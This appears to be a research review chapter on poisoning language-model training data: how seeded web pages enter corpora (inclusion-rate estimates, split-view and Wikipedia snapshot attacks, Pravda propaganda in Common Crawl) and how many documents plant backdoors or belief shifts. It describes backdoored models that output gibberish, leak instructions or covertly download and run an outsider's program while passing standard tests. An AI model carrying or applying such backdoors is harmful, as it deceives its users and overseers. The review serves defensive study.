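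Real publishers keep revising their pages as the rankings change. *The Search for Stability* (Madmon, Pipano and colleagues, 2023) studied publishers who want to rank first without straying too far from their original documents. It found that when an engine ranks purely by probable relevance, the contest often has no stable outcome, because some publisher can always gain by changing a page again. According to *Competitive Retrieval* (2024), publishers who do not know the ranking formula have good reason to imitate whatever ranked highest before. A spammer who reaches the top therefore shows rivals what to copy. However, models in this field often assume that publishers know more than spammers do. For example, *Stability in Competitive Search with Results Diversification* (2026) does not cover publishers who do not know the ranking function.

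### Spam for rare queries

A spammer can avoid expensive contests by choosing queries that few others want. Ben Basat, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2017), in *A Game Theoretic Analysis of the Adversarial Retrieval Setting*, describe the choice with a simple model. Each publisher writes about one topic, all write equally well, and the engine picks at random which page on the topic to rank first. If topic j attracts a share D(j) of all queries and k publishers write about it, each of them can expect

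payoff = D(j) / k

A newcomer that joins nine publishers on a topic with 60 percent of the queries gets 6 percent of all queries, so it would get more from an uncontested topic with only 7 percent.

The model counts only first place. Ben Basat and colleagues justify this with evidence that searchers pay most attention to the top results and often rewrite a query instead of reading further down. The MOONKIS orders suggest that lower places can have some value too, but the argument for avoiding crowded topics still holds if they are counted.

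Rare queries also have less competition. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina point out that an obscure term may have only a couple of relevant pages, so a spam page can appear among the top results even with low scores. Thomas Germain's hot-dog page benefited from the same lack of competition.

Liao, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Characterizing Long-tail SEO Spam on Cloud Web Hosting Services*, measured this kind of spam on ten cheap or free hosting services, including Amazon S3 and Google Drive. Their software identified 318,470 doorway pages. They extracted 236,368 long, specific phrases that these pages seemed to target, such as "green coffee bean cleanse australia", and tracked Google's results for them from October 2014 to October 2015.

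On average, 6 percent of the doorway pages appeared in the top ten for their phrases, and 32 percent appeared in the top 100. It was easier to rank highly for longer phrases and for phrases in languages other than English. Phrases for which a doorway ranked first had about eight words on average, while six-word phrases were associated with a rank of around ten. Most of the pages did nothing more sophisticated than repeat their phrases, and the researchers note that this kind of spam does not need the usual network of links.

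The 6 percent success rate is high for such crude pages, but about 94 percent of them still missed the top ten, even where there was little competition. Some failed because hosting companies were deleting doorways throughout the year. The researchers took the phrases from the spam pages themselves, so they knew what the spammers were targeting but not how many people searched for those phrases.

A spammer who targets rare queries needs thousands of pages because each page targets a different query and each query brings so few visitors. Unlike pages in a link farm, these pages don't raise one another's rankings. This is the form of search spam closest to corpus seeding, where documents also work independently, but each page still has to rank well for its phrase.

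Each page earns very little. Liao and colleagues could count one campaign's clicks because its link-shortening service publishes them. The campaign's 384 pages received 1,495 clicks in October 2014. At 26.5 cents a click, a rate the researchers took from earlier studies, the campaign would have earned $396 that month, or about one dollar per page.

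## Estimating the chance that a seeded page enters a corpus

Most attempts to seed a document probably fail, even though the document does not have to outrank anything. Someone has to get the text onto a public web page, a crawler has to fetch the page, extraction software has to keep the text, and the developer's filters have to let the document through. The inclusion probability, the chance that one attempt ends up in the finished training corpus, is the product of the chances of passing each step.

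Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated such a chain from end to end. They call their method HALFLIFE and write it as

P(include) = P(injectable) × P(captured) × P(not filtered)

The formula's first term is the chance that an outsider can add text to a given page. The second is the chance that the text remains after a crawler stores the page and software extracts its contents. The third is the chance that the document then passes the filters. The second and third terms are calculated only for pages that passed the earlier steps. The researchers applied the formula to comment sections, where outsiders can add text to pages they do not own.

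### From 181,857 pages to 0.13 percent

To estimate P(injectable), Graf and colleagues scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl's December 2025 crawl for signs of comment software. They found comments on 3.4 percent of the pages, which gives an estimate of 0.034.

The researchers used archived pages rather than post on live websites, which could have harmed the sites and their users. They replaced the real comments with planted questions and answers, averaging 37.5 words per pair, then extracted the text with Resiliparse, the program that Olmo 3's developers used. An extractor is designed to keep a page's main text and discard menus and other standard elements. The planted text survived in 71.9 percent of cases. In a separate test on a private copy of WordPress, the most common comment platform, a posted comment appeared in both the stored page and the extracted text.

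For the last term, they ran three of Olmo 3's filters in sequence. The rule-based filters let through 28.8 percent of the pages. An English-language filter passed 40.4 percent of those, and a quality classifier, with a separate threshold for each topic, passed 47.1 percent of the rest:

0.288 × 0.404 × 0.471 ≈ 0.055

A further filter for duplicate documents made no difference. The whole chain then comes to

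0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13 percent

| Gate | Share that passes | Pages left from 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 3,400 |
| The planted text survives extraction | 71.9% | 2,445 |
| Rule-based filters | 28.8% | 704 |
| English-language filter | 40.4% | 284 |
| Quality classifier | 47.1% | 134 |

The paper's introduction gives the result as 0.15 percent. Rounding in the three factors cannot explain the gap, but the gap is small compared with the uncertainty in the factors.

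### A share of all crawled pages

Most crawled pages accept no comments, and the 0.13 percent figure includes them all as failures. For a page that does have comments, the estimate is 0.719 × 0.055, or about 4 percent, which is roughly thirty times higher.

A defender who took 0.13 percent as the chance that each posted comment enters the corpus would badly underestimate how much a campaign could place. Graf and colleagues calculate that a seeder who wants n documents in the corpus must try n / p pages, where p is the inclusion probability. To get 100 documents in, a seeder who picked crawled pages blindly would have to try about 75,000, while one who tried only pages with comments would need about 2,500.

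Graf and colleagues also point out that 0.13 percent is more than Wikipedia's share of Olmo 3's data pool, which is 0.067 percent of documents. But the first figure is a share of raw crawled pages, while the second is a share of a curated pool. The December 2025 crawl also contains 2.16 billion pages, according to Common Crawl, so a seeder would have to comment on about 73 million pages to affect 0.13 percent of it.

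Even the 4 percent figure is probably too high for real comments. Graf and colleagues treat every page with comments as open to a seeder, but a larger scan in their appendix found 372,883 pages with comment platforms, of which 84,429 (23 percent) let people post without an account. If the same share held in the main sample, the overall estimate for someone who created no accounts would fall from 0.13 to about 0.03 percent. They acknowledge that they may have overestimated the opportunity, because they cannot tell from a stored page how a site defends against automated posting. They also drew their sample from pages that Common Crawl had already fetched, and a new comment can enter the archive only if the crawler returns while the comment is still there.

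The planted text seems to matter less than the page around it. The filters score whole documents, so a short comment under a long article usually passes or fails with the article. Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2 percent of the time, compared with 5.5 percent for pages with planted comments, a difference the researchers do not consider significant. They also had a language model revise planted comments over several rounds using feedback from the filters, but the comments did not survive significantly more often. A defender who filters only by whole-page scores is therefore unlikely to separate a good article from a planted comment beneath it.

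These figures all come from one openly documented pipeline for English text. A company that uses its own crawler or trains on other languages could have a much higher or lower inclusion rate. Graf and colleagues also trained small models on planted comments and found that the models' preferences shifted, but the inclusion estimate does not depend on that result.

### Text that never reaches the archive

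Programmatic advertising networks sell space on web pages by automated auction, so a buyer can place content on many sites without asking each owner. But Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements in about 1.06 million advertising slots on 330,567 pages from the same crawl. Almost 93 percent of the slots were empty placeholders, because Common Crawl stores the HTML that a server sends and does not run the JavaScript that later fills the slots.

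Even a crawler that runs JavaScript would not help the advertiser much. The researchers revisited 10,000 of the pages with an automated browser, which found 40,746 advertising slots. About three quarters now held an advertisement inside a separate frame, whose contents the browser keeps apart from the host page's text. Another 5.6 percent contained readable text, but none of it came from an advertiser. Two thirds of that text was topic links that Google generates when no advertisement fills a slot, and the rest was stray program code. P(captured) is therefore close to zero, however many pages carry the advertisement. The result does not cover sponsored articles, which a site owner approves and publishes as part of the page.

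The same technical limit has hampered a propaganda operation that Google's threat analysts named Glassbridge in 2024, a group of Chinese public relations firms whose websites republish Chinese state media. Common Crawl has archived many of their pages, but DFRLab checked several and found no article text in any of them, because the sites load their articles through JavaScript. Press releases on the same domains do not depend on JavaScript, and Common Crawl stores them in full. A count of archived addresses would not distinguish the pages without article text from the press releases.

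### A check against real pages

Graf and colleagues simulated their plantings, while *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tracked pages that opponents of AI companies had put on the web. Some came from Poison Fountain, the project that feeds corrupted text and code to crawlers. Others came from tarpits, programs that waste a crawler's time by trapping it in an endless maze of generated pages.

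The researchers found eight public web addresses that Reddit users had identified as sources of such material, and searched for them in Common Crawl's six monthly crawls from January to June 2026. Only three of the eight had contributed anything, for a total of 564 distinct documents. Nepenthes, a tarpit that generates plausible-looking nonsense, supplied 495 of these, while Poison Fountain's own feed supplied only 14. Of the other five addresses, one blocked AI crawlers, one loaded its text in the browser as Glassbridge does, one returned only "too many requests" messages, one served ordinary blog pages, and one did not appear in the archive at all.

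To estimate the chance that planted material would enter a corpus, Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the pipelines behind three public text collections: FineWeb, DCLM-Baseline and the older C4. They ran the planted material and a sample of ordinary crawled pages through each pipeline.

| Material | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM-Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary crawled pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
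| Archived Nepenthes pages | 3.0% | 6.1% | 5.9% |

Poison Fountain's text passed two of the pipelines at a higher rate than ordinary pages, mainly because it is in English, whereas only 28 percent of the ordinary pages were. The rates for ordinary pages differ by a factor of about 75 between C4 and DCLM-Baseline. No pipeline is strictest for every kind of text. DCLM-Baseline removed nearly all of the Poison Fountain text but kept more of the Nepenthes nonsense than FineWeb did. An inclusion estimate for one corpus is therefore a poor guide to another, which seriously limits how far a defender can generalise from HALFLIFE's 0.13 percent.

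Computer code had a much higher survival rate. Zhang and colleagues also rebuilt the pipeline that prepared training data for StarCoder2, a family of code-writing models. It kept 93.6 percent of Poison Fountain's code and 95.0 percent of ordinary code from GitHub. Two thirds of the Poison Fountain code that the researchers sampled and checked by hand contained errors, such as broken logic. But StarCoder2's training code comes from public repositories, and the researchers only assumed that Poison Fountain's code would get into one.

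Zhang and colleagues then looked for the planted pages in a finished corpus. The public version of FineWeb covers crawls up to June 2025, and four of the 2025 crawls had captured 53 Nepenthes pages. The researchers searched two of those crawls' contributions to FineWeb, more than 443 million documents, and found one Nepenthes page. Its timestamp matched the Common Crawl record to the second. The crawl it came from had captured 34 Nepenthes pages, so at a survival rate of 3 percent the expected number was

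34 × 0.03 ≈ 1

The agreement is encouraging, but a single page is weak evidence for the rate. If the true rate were 3 percent, a search like this would find nothing about 35 percent of the time. The page is much better evidence that a seeded page can enter the corpus, because this one passed every step.

### Pravda pages in Common Crawl

When a seeder builds new websites, as the Pravda network does, inclusion depends on whether a crawler finds each site and how much of it the crawler fetches. HALFLIFE assumes that the pages have already been crawled. According to the Mozilla Foundation (2024), Common Crawl does not contain the entire web or a representative sample of it, and its automated crawling gives some domains priority over others.

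In April 2026, DFRLab reported that the number of the network's English-language pages in Common Crawl rose from 37 in November 2024 to roughly 40,000 a year later. DFRLab attributes the increase partly to a site map that lists the network's pages for crawlers, and thinks Common Crawl's software had probably come to rate the domain as more valuable.

The archive still held only a small part of the network's output. According to CheckFirst's *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset* (2026), the English-language hub had published 2.4 million articles by 28 October 2026, out of 15 million across the network. About a third of the 15 million date from 2026. If the English hub grew at the same pace as the rest, it had about 1.6 million articles at the end of 2025, of which Common Crawl had archived around 2.5 percent. This estimate is rough, partly because Common Crawl's coverage of a single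 website is, as the organization warns, harder to measure than it seems.

DFRLab presents the archived pages as a sign that propaganda has already compromised training data, but cautions that archiving does not guarantee inclusion in any model's training data. In the ordinary sample from Zhang and colleagues, about 31 percent of English pages survived the FineWeb pipeline, 54 percent survived C4 and less than 1 percent survived DCLM-Baseline, assuming that only English pages could pass. At these rates, about 12,000 of the 40,000 Pravda pages would enter a corpus built like FineWeb, 22,000 would enter one like C4 and about 300 would enter one like DCLM-Baseline. Pravda's pages may survive at a higher or lower rate than the average English page, and the network's heavy copying could reduce all three numbers.

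Some developers also block such pages by domain. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a multilingual model, describes filtering web domains in every language to help remove Russian state propaganda, and cites the Pravda network as a reason. Pages from a blocked domain have almost no chance of entering that developer's corpus, however many of them Common Crawl holds.

DFRLab tried to test inclusion directly with an earlier Russian operation. Common Crawl archived nearly 10,000 pages from a site called Reliable Russian News (RRN) during 2023. DFRLab gave the openings of RRN articles to Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model whose training data ended in December 2023, but the model did not complete the articles. DFRLab concluded that archiving was not enough to get the material into the training data. Meta's filters may have removed it, but language models reproduce only some of their training text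 word for word, so this result does not show that the pages were absent.

Searching a finished corpus gives a firmer answer, at least when its developer has made it public. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, searched FineWeb and its multilingual companion for pages from state media. From Russian outlets, they found 8.26 million pages in English and 6.22 million in other languages. These totals include repeats, because FineWeb's developers removed duplicates only within each monthly crawl. Removing duplicates across the whole collection would reduce the total for all countries from 118 million pages to 58 million.

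These pages come from official outlets, not from the Pravda network. But Pravda republishes Russian state media, so some of the material it spreads may already be in FineWeb even if no Pravda page is.

Decisions by other publishers can also change how prominent propaganda becomes in a corpus. Among the English state-media pages in FineWeb, the share from outlets under government editorial control rose from 39 percent in 2013 to 93 percent in 2025. The sharpest rise began in late 2024, and the researchers think publishers caused it by closing their sites to crawlers. The number of pages from editorially independent broadcasters fell to a fraction of its earlier level, while the number from controlled outlets changed far less. State media of both kinds still made up only 0.19 percent of the English pages in 2025. Their share can be much larger in languages with little text online, such as Uyghur,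 where it reaches 17.8 percent and a campaign would have far less other text to compete with.

A corpus search can miscount seeded pages if its list of addresses includes unrelated sites. Brandizzi's *The Digital Poisoners* reported almost 29,000 documents from Pravda-related domains in Nemotron, a filtered collection from the chip company Nvidia. But his wider search of Common Crawl found thousands of such documents from 2013, about a decade before the Pravda network existed. About a third of the documents were in Ukrainian and another third in Slovak, and both countries have established newspapers with Pravda in their names. Brandizzi classed only 2.68 percent of the documents as hardcore propaganda. His search probably mixed ordinary journalism with the network's output, so the Nemotron figure is poor evidence that the network's pages entered the corpus.

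### The route through known sources

A seeded page is much more likely to enter a corpus if the seeder knows in advance which pages the developer will use. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, studied two ways to exploit this knowledge.

The first attack affects collections that consist of a list of web addresses. Developers of image models often use lists that pair each image's address with a caption, and everyone who wants the images has to download them from the original sites. Some of those sites' domain names have since expired. A new owner can put different images at the old addresses, and anyone who downloads the collection afterwards will receive them. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning because the list's maker and later downloaders receive different content.

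"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" estimated that $60 a year would have bought enough expired domains to control 0.01 percent of the images in either of two popular collections, LAION-400M and COYO-700M. To find out whether people still downloaded such collections, the researchers bought a few expired domains from each of ten collections and recorded the requests. They logged more than 800 downloads that they could have altered, but answered the requests with only an error message. They also looked for signs that someone had already used the method and found none.

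The second attack concerns Wikipedia. Editors often remove vandalism within minutes, but many training corpora use periodic snapshots rather than the live pages. If a snapshot captures a malicious edit before an editor removes it, the edit stays there permanently. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker who exploited the snapshots' predictable schedule could have got malicious edits to 6.5 percent of English Wikipedia articles into a snapshot. For other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95 to 25.3 percent, with a median of 8.2 percent.

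They calculated these figures from public edit histories without changing any articles. They consider 6.5 percent a conservative estimate, but expect Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing and bans on abusive users to keep a real attacker from reaching it. The estimate covers only entry into the snapshot, so a developer's filters could still remove an altered article.

Both attacks rely on a predictable source, whereas HALFLIFE is for a seeder who does not know which pages a developer will use. Predictable sources offer far fewer places to plant text. Wikipedia contributes less than one document in a thousand to Olmo 3's pool, and its editors watch for abuse. Split-view poisoning does not directly apply to Common Crawl text, because the archive stores the pages themselves and a later change of ownership cannot alter the stored copy.

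Dataset maintainers have partly closed the first route. By the paper's 2024 revision, six of the ten collections had published cryptographic hashes, which are fingerprints that change if even one byte of an image changes. Carlini and colleagues also added an option to the most popular download program, img2dataset, to reject any image whose hash does not match.

Checking images against their original hashes protects a collection only if people turn the check on. A strict check also discards every image that has changed, even harmlessly. Of the 3.3 million images in one collection from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Most of the others had probably changed for harmless reasons, such as resizing. LAION-400M's maintainers made the hashes optional, and none of the three new collections that appeared after the paper's first release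 included them.

Progress on Wikipedia is less clear. Carlini and colleagues suggested taking the articles in random order, or holding each snapshot back long enough for trusted editors to correct it. Researchers at the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out, but the paper's 2024 revision does not report that the foundation adopted either change.

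## Estimating how many seeded documents change a model

The number of seeded documents a campaign needs depends on the change its operators want. A backdoor changes a model's behavior only when a trigger phrase appears, and the phrase can be one that hardly anyone else has written. A belief shift changes a model's answers on a subject that many other people write about, such as whether Boeing makes better aircraft than Airbus. A persona effect changes a general disposition, such as how readily a model deceives people when it plays an AI assistant. In published experiments, the number of documents ranges from 250 for a simple backdoor to several million for a change of disposition.

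The result also depends on whether researchers test the model before or after post-training. Pretraining produces a base model, which only continues text. Developers then turn it into a chatbot through post-training, which usually starts with supervised fine-tuning on example conversations, often followed by training on pairs of better and worse answers. An effect that is strong in the base model can be weak or absent in the chatbot.

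### How other text on a subject competes

If a trigger phrase occurs only in seeded documents, every example in the corpus agrees about what comes after it. On Boeing and Airbus, other writers finish similar sentences differently, and the model learns from them as well. In the simplest account, a model reproduces the proportions in its training text. If s seeded passages give one answer to a question and c competing passages give another, then

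P(seeded answer) = s / (s + c)

As a hypothetical example, if a corpus contained 250 seeded passages and 250 competing ones, the model would give the seeded answer half the time. With 25,000 competing passages, it would do so about 1 percent of the time. The formula does not include the rest of the corpus, so a model's answers are easier to influence on a subject with little written about it than on a popular one, however large the corpus.

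Real models follow these proportions only loosely. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that the frequency of a fact in the corpus strongly predicts whether a model can recall it. But in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026), researchers trained small models on problems that each occurred twice, once with the right answer and once with a wrong one. If only frequency mattered, the models would have preferred the right answer half the time. Models with up to 26 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) did no better, but one with 86 million preferred the right answer 59 percent of the time when the errors were random. This effect may not extend to errors that are consistent with one another, as a propagandist's stories usually are.

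The style of seeded documents also affects how much they change a model. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, found that when documents conflict, models favour those whose features resemble most of their training data. Counting seeded and competing passages therefore gives only a rough forecast. When the seeder is trying to change a disposition, even counting is difficult, because the competing text includes everything in the corpus about how similar characters behave.

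### 250 documents for a simple backdoor

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, produced the best-known estimate for backdoors. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Half of the training runs used about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. The rest, all with the two smallest sizes, used half or double that amount. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 seeded documents at random positions into each corpus, which ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They repeated every combination three times, for 72 models in all.

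The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers compared the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, and a rise of more than 50 meant the output was noticeably garbled. The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 or 500 documents, but the backdoor failed with 100.

The seeded documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain

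250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens

The seeded documents made up 0.0035 percent of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016 percent for the 13-billion-parameter model. Their share fell by a factor of about 22 without weakening the backdoor. Doubling the size of a clean corpus therefore gives a developer little protection against this kind of attack, and a larger corpus gives seeders more places to plant text.

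Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. They resumed the training of an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and varied the share of planted text from 0.1 to 5 percent. Success depended mainly on how many planted examples the model had processed. When they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, an 80 percent success rate took between 50 and 90 planted examples, whether the dataset held 1,000 examples or 100,000. They also fitted a formula to those results, in which n is the size of the dataset and β the number of planted examples:

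success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^β)

Solving it for an 80 percent success rate shows that a dataset 100 times larger needs only about 17 percent more planted examples.

The figure of 250 applies to one behaviour under one set of training conditions. In the GPT-3.5 experiments, lowering the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the model, raised the required number from 20 to 90. Planted examples also had less effect when many arrived in the same batch, perhaps because the model then received fewer separate updates from them. *SilentCall* (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times to make a hidden call to a software tool. No run with fewer than 750 planted examples succeeded, whatever the amount of clean data, and success became common only at about 1,000 or more. The number of planted examples again mattered more than their share of the training data, but more of them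 were needed.

Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they tested a narrow set of backdoors. Backdoors that make a model produce gibberish or switch languages are easy to measure and do little harm. The researchers leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more data. Their largest model also has only 13 billion parameters.

### Which backdoors survive post-training

The 250-document result describes base models. In an appendix, Souly and colleagues took the model that switched to German and fine-tuned it on 2,000 examples of German questions with English answers. The backdoor's success rate dropped almost to zero. This test favoured the defence, because the examples directly opposed the planted behaviour, and a developer who doesn't know about a backdoor can't write such examples deliberately.

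In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang, Rando and colleagues tested whether seeded backdoors survive ordinary post-training. They trained five models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, with 0.1 percent of the data seeded, and then applied supervised fine-tuning and preference training. A backdoor that made the model output gibberish survived and worked on up to 100 percent of prompts. One that made the model repeat its confidential instructions also survived. A third, meant to make the model obey harmful requests, had no measurable effect on safety after post-training.

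Zhang and colleagues lowered the seeding rate for the gibberish backdoor and found a clear effect down to 0.001 percent, or a million tokens. The next rate they tried, 0.0001 percent, amounted to only 100,000 tokens. This fits the later result, in which 168,000 tokens failed and 420,000 succeeded. But because they trained every model on the same amount of text, the number of seeded documents and their share of the corpus always changed together, and the experiment could not show which of the two mattered.

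Post-training seems most likely to remove a behaviour that it trains against. Safety examples teach a model to refuse harmful requests, which conflicts with a backdoor that makes it obey them. Ordinary conversations don't contain the trigger that makes a model produce gibberish, so they don't teach it to respond to that trigger differently.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a much more dangerous behaviour, a backdoor that made an agent issue a command to download and run an outsider's program. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then turned them into agents that operate a computer through typed commands. All the post-training data was clean. They gave each agent 32 attempts at every prompt and counted a success if any attempt contained the backdoor's command.

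One version of the backdoor was triggered by a kind of file path that can occur in a user's ordinary work. At a seeding rate of 0.1 percent, it succeeded on 92.0 percent of prompts after the 4-billion-parameter model's supervised fine-tuning, 91.3 percent after preference training and 92.7 percent after reinforcement learning. The final rates for the two smaller models were 51.9 and 13.1 percent. With a rare string of characters as the trigger, the largest model's final rate was 10.5 percent. On a standard set of commands without a trigger, none of the models ran the planted command, and their ordinary abilities were about the same as those of clean models, so a developer who ran only the usual tests would not have noticed the backdoor.

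A rate of 0.1 percent is 100 million tokens here, about 240 times the 420,000 tokens in the 250-document experiment. Hu and colleagues still found some successes with the 4-billion-parameter model at 0.0005 percent, or 500,000 tokens, slightly more than in that experiment. But the 92.7 percent success rate came at 0.1 percent, with 200 times as much planted text.

### Shifting a preference between known companies

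Graf and colleagues, who estimated that 0.13 percent of attempted plantings reach a corpus, also provide the most detailed figures on belief shifts. They trained models of five sizes on web text that contained short passages favouring one company over another. The pairs were Citroen and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. Each run covered one pair and used 40 different passages, repeated until they made up 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1 percent of the training tokens.

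The researchers then gave each model 20 new pairs of sentences that differed only in which company they favoured, and recorded how often the model assigned a higher probability to the sentence favouring the chosen company. Clean base models did so 52 to 55 percent of the time. The table gives the percentage-point increase over a clean model of the same size, first for the base model and then after supervised fine-tuning on clean conversations.

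| Model size | Seeding rate 0.001% | Seeding rate 0.01% | Seeding rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0, then +1.8 | +9.5, then +5.5 | +18.6, then +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7, then +3.1 | +16.0, then +5.3 | +20.1, then +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5, then +4.2 | +15.1, then +2.9 | +19.6, then +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1, then +1.5 | +17.6, then +2.7 | +20.7, then +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2, then +2.3 | +18.7, then +3.3 | +19.0, then +2.6 |

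The base models shifted by 3 to 21 points, but fine-tuning removed most of the effect, especially in the larger models. At the highest rate, the 65-million-parameter model kept about 40 percent of its shift and the 1.3-billion-parameter model about 14 percent. Planting 100 times as much text made almost no difference to the 1.3-billion model after fine-tuning. A shift of two or three points is hard to distinguish from chance with only three pairs of companies and 20 test pairs for each. In a separate test with plainer passages, without question-and-answer labels, the 1.3-billion model had no remaining shift.

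Zhang and colleagues produced a more lasting effect. They planted preferences for 50 pairs of products and 50 factual errors, such as the claim that Mont Blanc is taller than Everest. At a seeding rate of 0.1 percent, models of up to 7 billion parameters still consistently favored the planted answers after fine-tuning and preference training. If the researchers divided the planted text evenly, each belief received about a million tokens. Graf and colleagues used about 52 million tokens for one pair of companies in their largest run, yet most of the shift disappeared. The amount of text therefore cannot explain the difference, but the two teams' different post-training data may explain part of it.

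False medical claims can also change a model at a low seeding rate. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber et al., 2025) reports that replacing 0.001 percent of the tokens in The Pile, a public training collection, with medical misinformation made the resulting models more likely to repeat medical errors. The paper's supplement lists how often medical terms occur in the collection. Terms related to depression, strokes and blood pressure are among the most common, and the names of particular drugs are among the rarest. If competing text matters as much as the simple formula suggests, it should take far fewer documents to make a model repeat false claims about an obscure drug than about blood pressure.

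### Whether count or share drives the shift

Graf and colleagues report seeding rates, but their figures also allow a rough calculation of how many times each model processed a planted passage. They do not make this calculation themselves. They trained each model on about 40 tokens per parameter, and their passages averaged 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens. For the 1.3-billion model at 0.001 percent, the number of exposures is

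1.3 billion × 40 × 0.00001 / 50 ≈ 10,400

For the 65-million model at 0.01 percent, it is

65 million × 40 × 0.0001 / 50 ≈ 5,200

The larger base model shifted by 11.2 points and the smaller one by 9.5. The larger model had twice as many exposures at a tenth of the seeding rate, so it should have shifted much less if the rate alone determined the effect. Other runs allow closer comparisons, with nearly equal exposures and a tenfold difference in seeding rate.

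| Approximate exposures | Lower seeding rate | Tenfold higher seeding rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5,200 to 5,700 | 709 million at 0.001%: +11.1 | 65 million at 0.01%: +9.5 |
| 10,400 to 12,000 | 1.3 billion at 0.001%: +11.2 | 150 million at 0.01%: +16.0 |
| 52,000 to 57,000 | 709 million at 0.01%: +17.6 | 65 million at 0.1%: +18.6 |
| 104,000 to 120,000 | 1.3 billion at 0.01%: +18.7 | 150 million at 0.1%: +20.1 |

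In three of the four rows, the base-model shifts differ by less than two points even though the share differs tenfold. Count predicts these shifts much better than share does. The exception in the second row may reflect a real effect of share or noise in a small test.

The calculation does not prove that clean text has no effect. In every row, the model with the lower seeding rate is also about ten times larger, and larger models tend to learn more from each example, so faster learning could roughly offset the greater dilution. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to train models of one size on corpora of different lengths that contain the same number of seeded passages, as Souly and colleagues did for the gibberish backdoor.

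It is also unclear how much competing text matters. The 709-million-parameter model trained on about 11 times as much web text as the 65-million-parameter model, and presumably on about 11 times as many sentences about the same companies, yet it shifted by a similar amount. Either its greater capacity to learn made up for the extra competing text, or few of those sentences compare the two companies directly enough to compete with the seeded documents.

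Other research suggests that the seeded documents' share of the corpus may still matter. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) describes abrupt thresholds in how models learn facts from a mixed corpus. These thresholds depend on the model's size and on the proportion of the mix that contains the facts. If belief shifts have similar thresholds, a number of passages that works in a small corpus could fail in a much larger one.

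Share is clearly the better measure for someone who wants to make a model worse in general, as Poison Fountain's organisers do. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained models on corpora with different proportions of corrupted text and measured how much their perplexity rose on clean text. The relative increase roughly followed a power law,

Δ ≈ C × ε^a

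Here ε is the corrupted share, and C and a depend on the model and how long it has trained. Cutting the share to a tenth cuts the damage to a tenth if a is 1, and to a hundredth if a is 2, the value Halder and colleagues derive for a simple smooth case. The exponents they measured were not whole numbers, but under any such law a fixed number of corrupted documents does less damage as the corpus grows, so a saboteur of this kind has to contaminate a noticeable part of the corpus.

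### Estimates for a corpus of 15 trillion tokens

Forecasts for a large model differ greatly depending on whether they use the number of seeded passages or their share of the corpus. In a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, a seeding rate of 0.001 percent means 150 million tokens, about 360 times as many as in the 250 backdoor documents. At 50 tokens each, that is 3 million passages. If the number of exposures determines the effect, as the comparison of base models suggests, about 10,400 passages might have the same effect.

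A defender can estimate how many plantings a seeder would have to attempt by dividing these numbers by 0.13 percent, the estimated inclusion rate for comments on randomly chosen pages. All the figures in the table are extrapolations.

| Effect in a base model | Seeded text needed | Share of 15 trillion tokens | Attempts at 0.13% inclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish backdoor | 250 documents | 0.0000028% | 190,000 |
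| Belief shift, if count decides | 10,400 passages | 0.0000035% | 8 million |
| Belief shift, if share decides | 3 million passages | 0.001% | 2.3 billion |

The number of documents in the last row exceeds the number of pages in one of Common Crawl's monthly crawls, so random commenting could not realistically reach it. An automated campaign could reach the number in the second row. Whether a corpus seeder can shift a large base model's beliefs therefore depends heavily on an unsettled question, which is whether the effect depends on the number of seeded documents or on their share of the training data.

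Both belief estimates probably understate the work a seeder would have to do. Graf and colleagues repeated 40 passages hundreds or thousands of times each, and some curation pipelines delete long passages that recur across a collection. The researchers also measured a slight preference between two similar companies, which is easier to change than a well-established fact. Finally, the estimates are for base models, and fine-tuning reduced the shift in the 1.3-billion-parameter model to two or three points.

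Experiments on implanting false facts in existing models suggest similar or larger numbers of documents. *Believe It or Not* (2025) trained models on 500 to 40,000 synthetic documents about a false fact. The models usually began to treat the fact as true after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 million to 5 million tokens, and less plausible facts needed more. Repeating a smaller set of documents worked well for the more plausible facts but less well for others. In one case, reducing the number of different documents from 40,000 to 2,000, with the same total amount of training, lowered a measure of belief from 80 to 50 percent.

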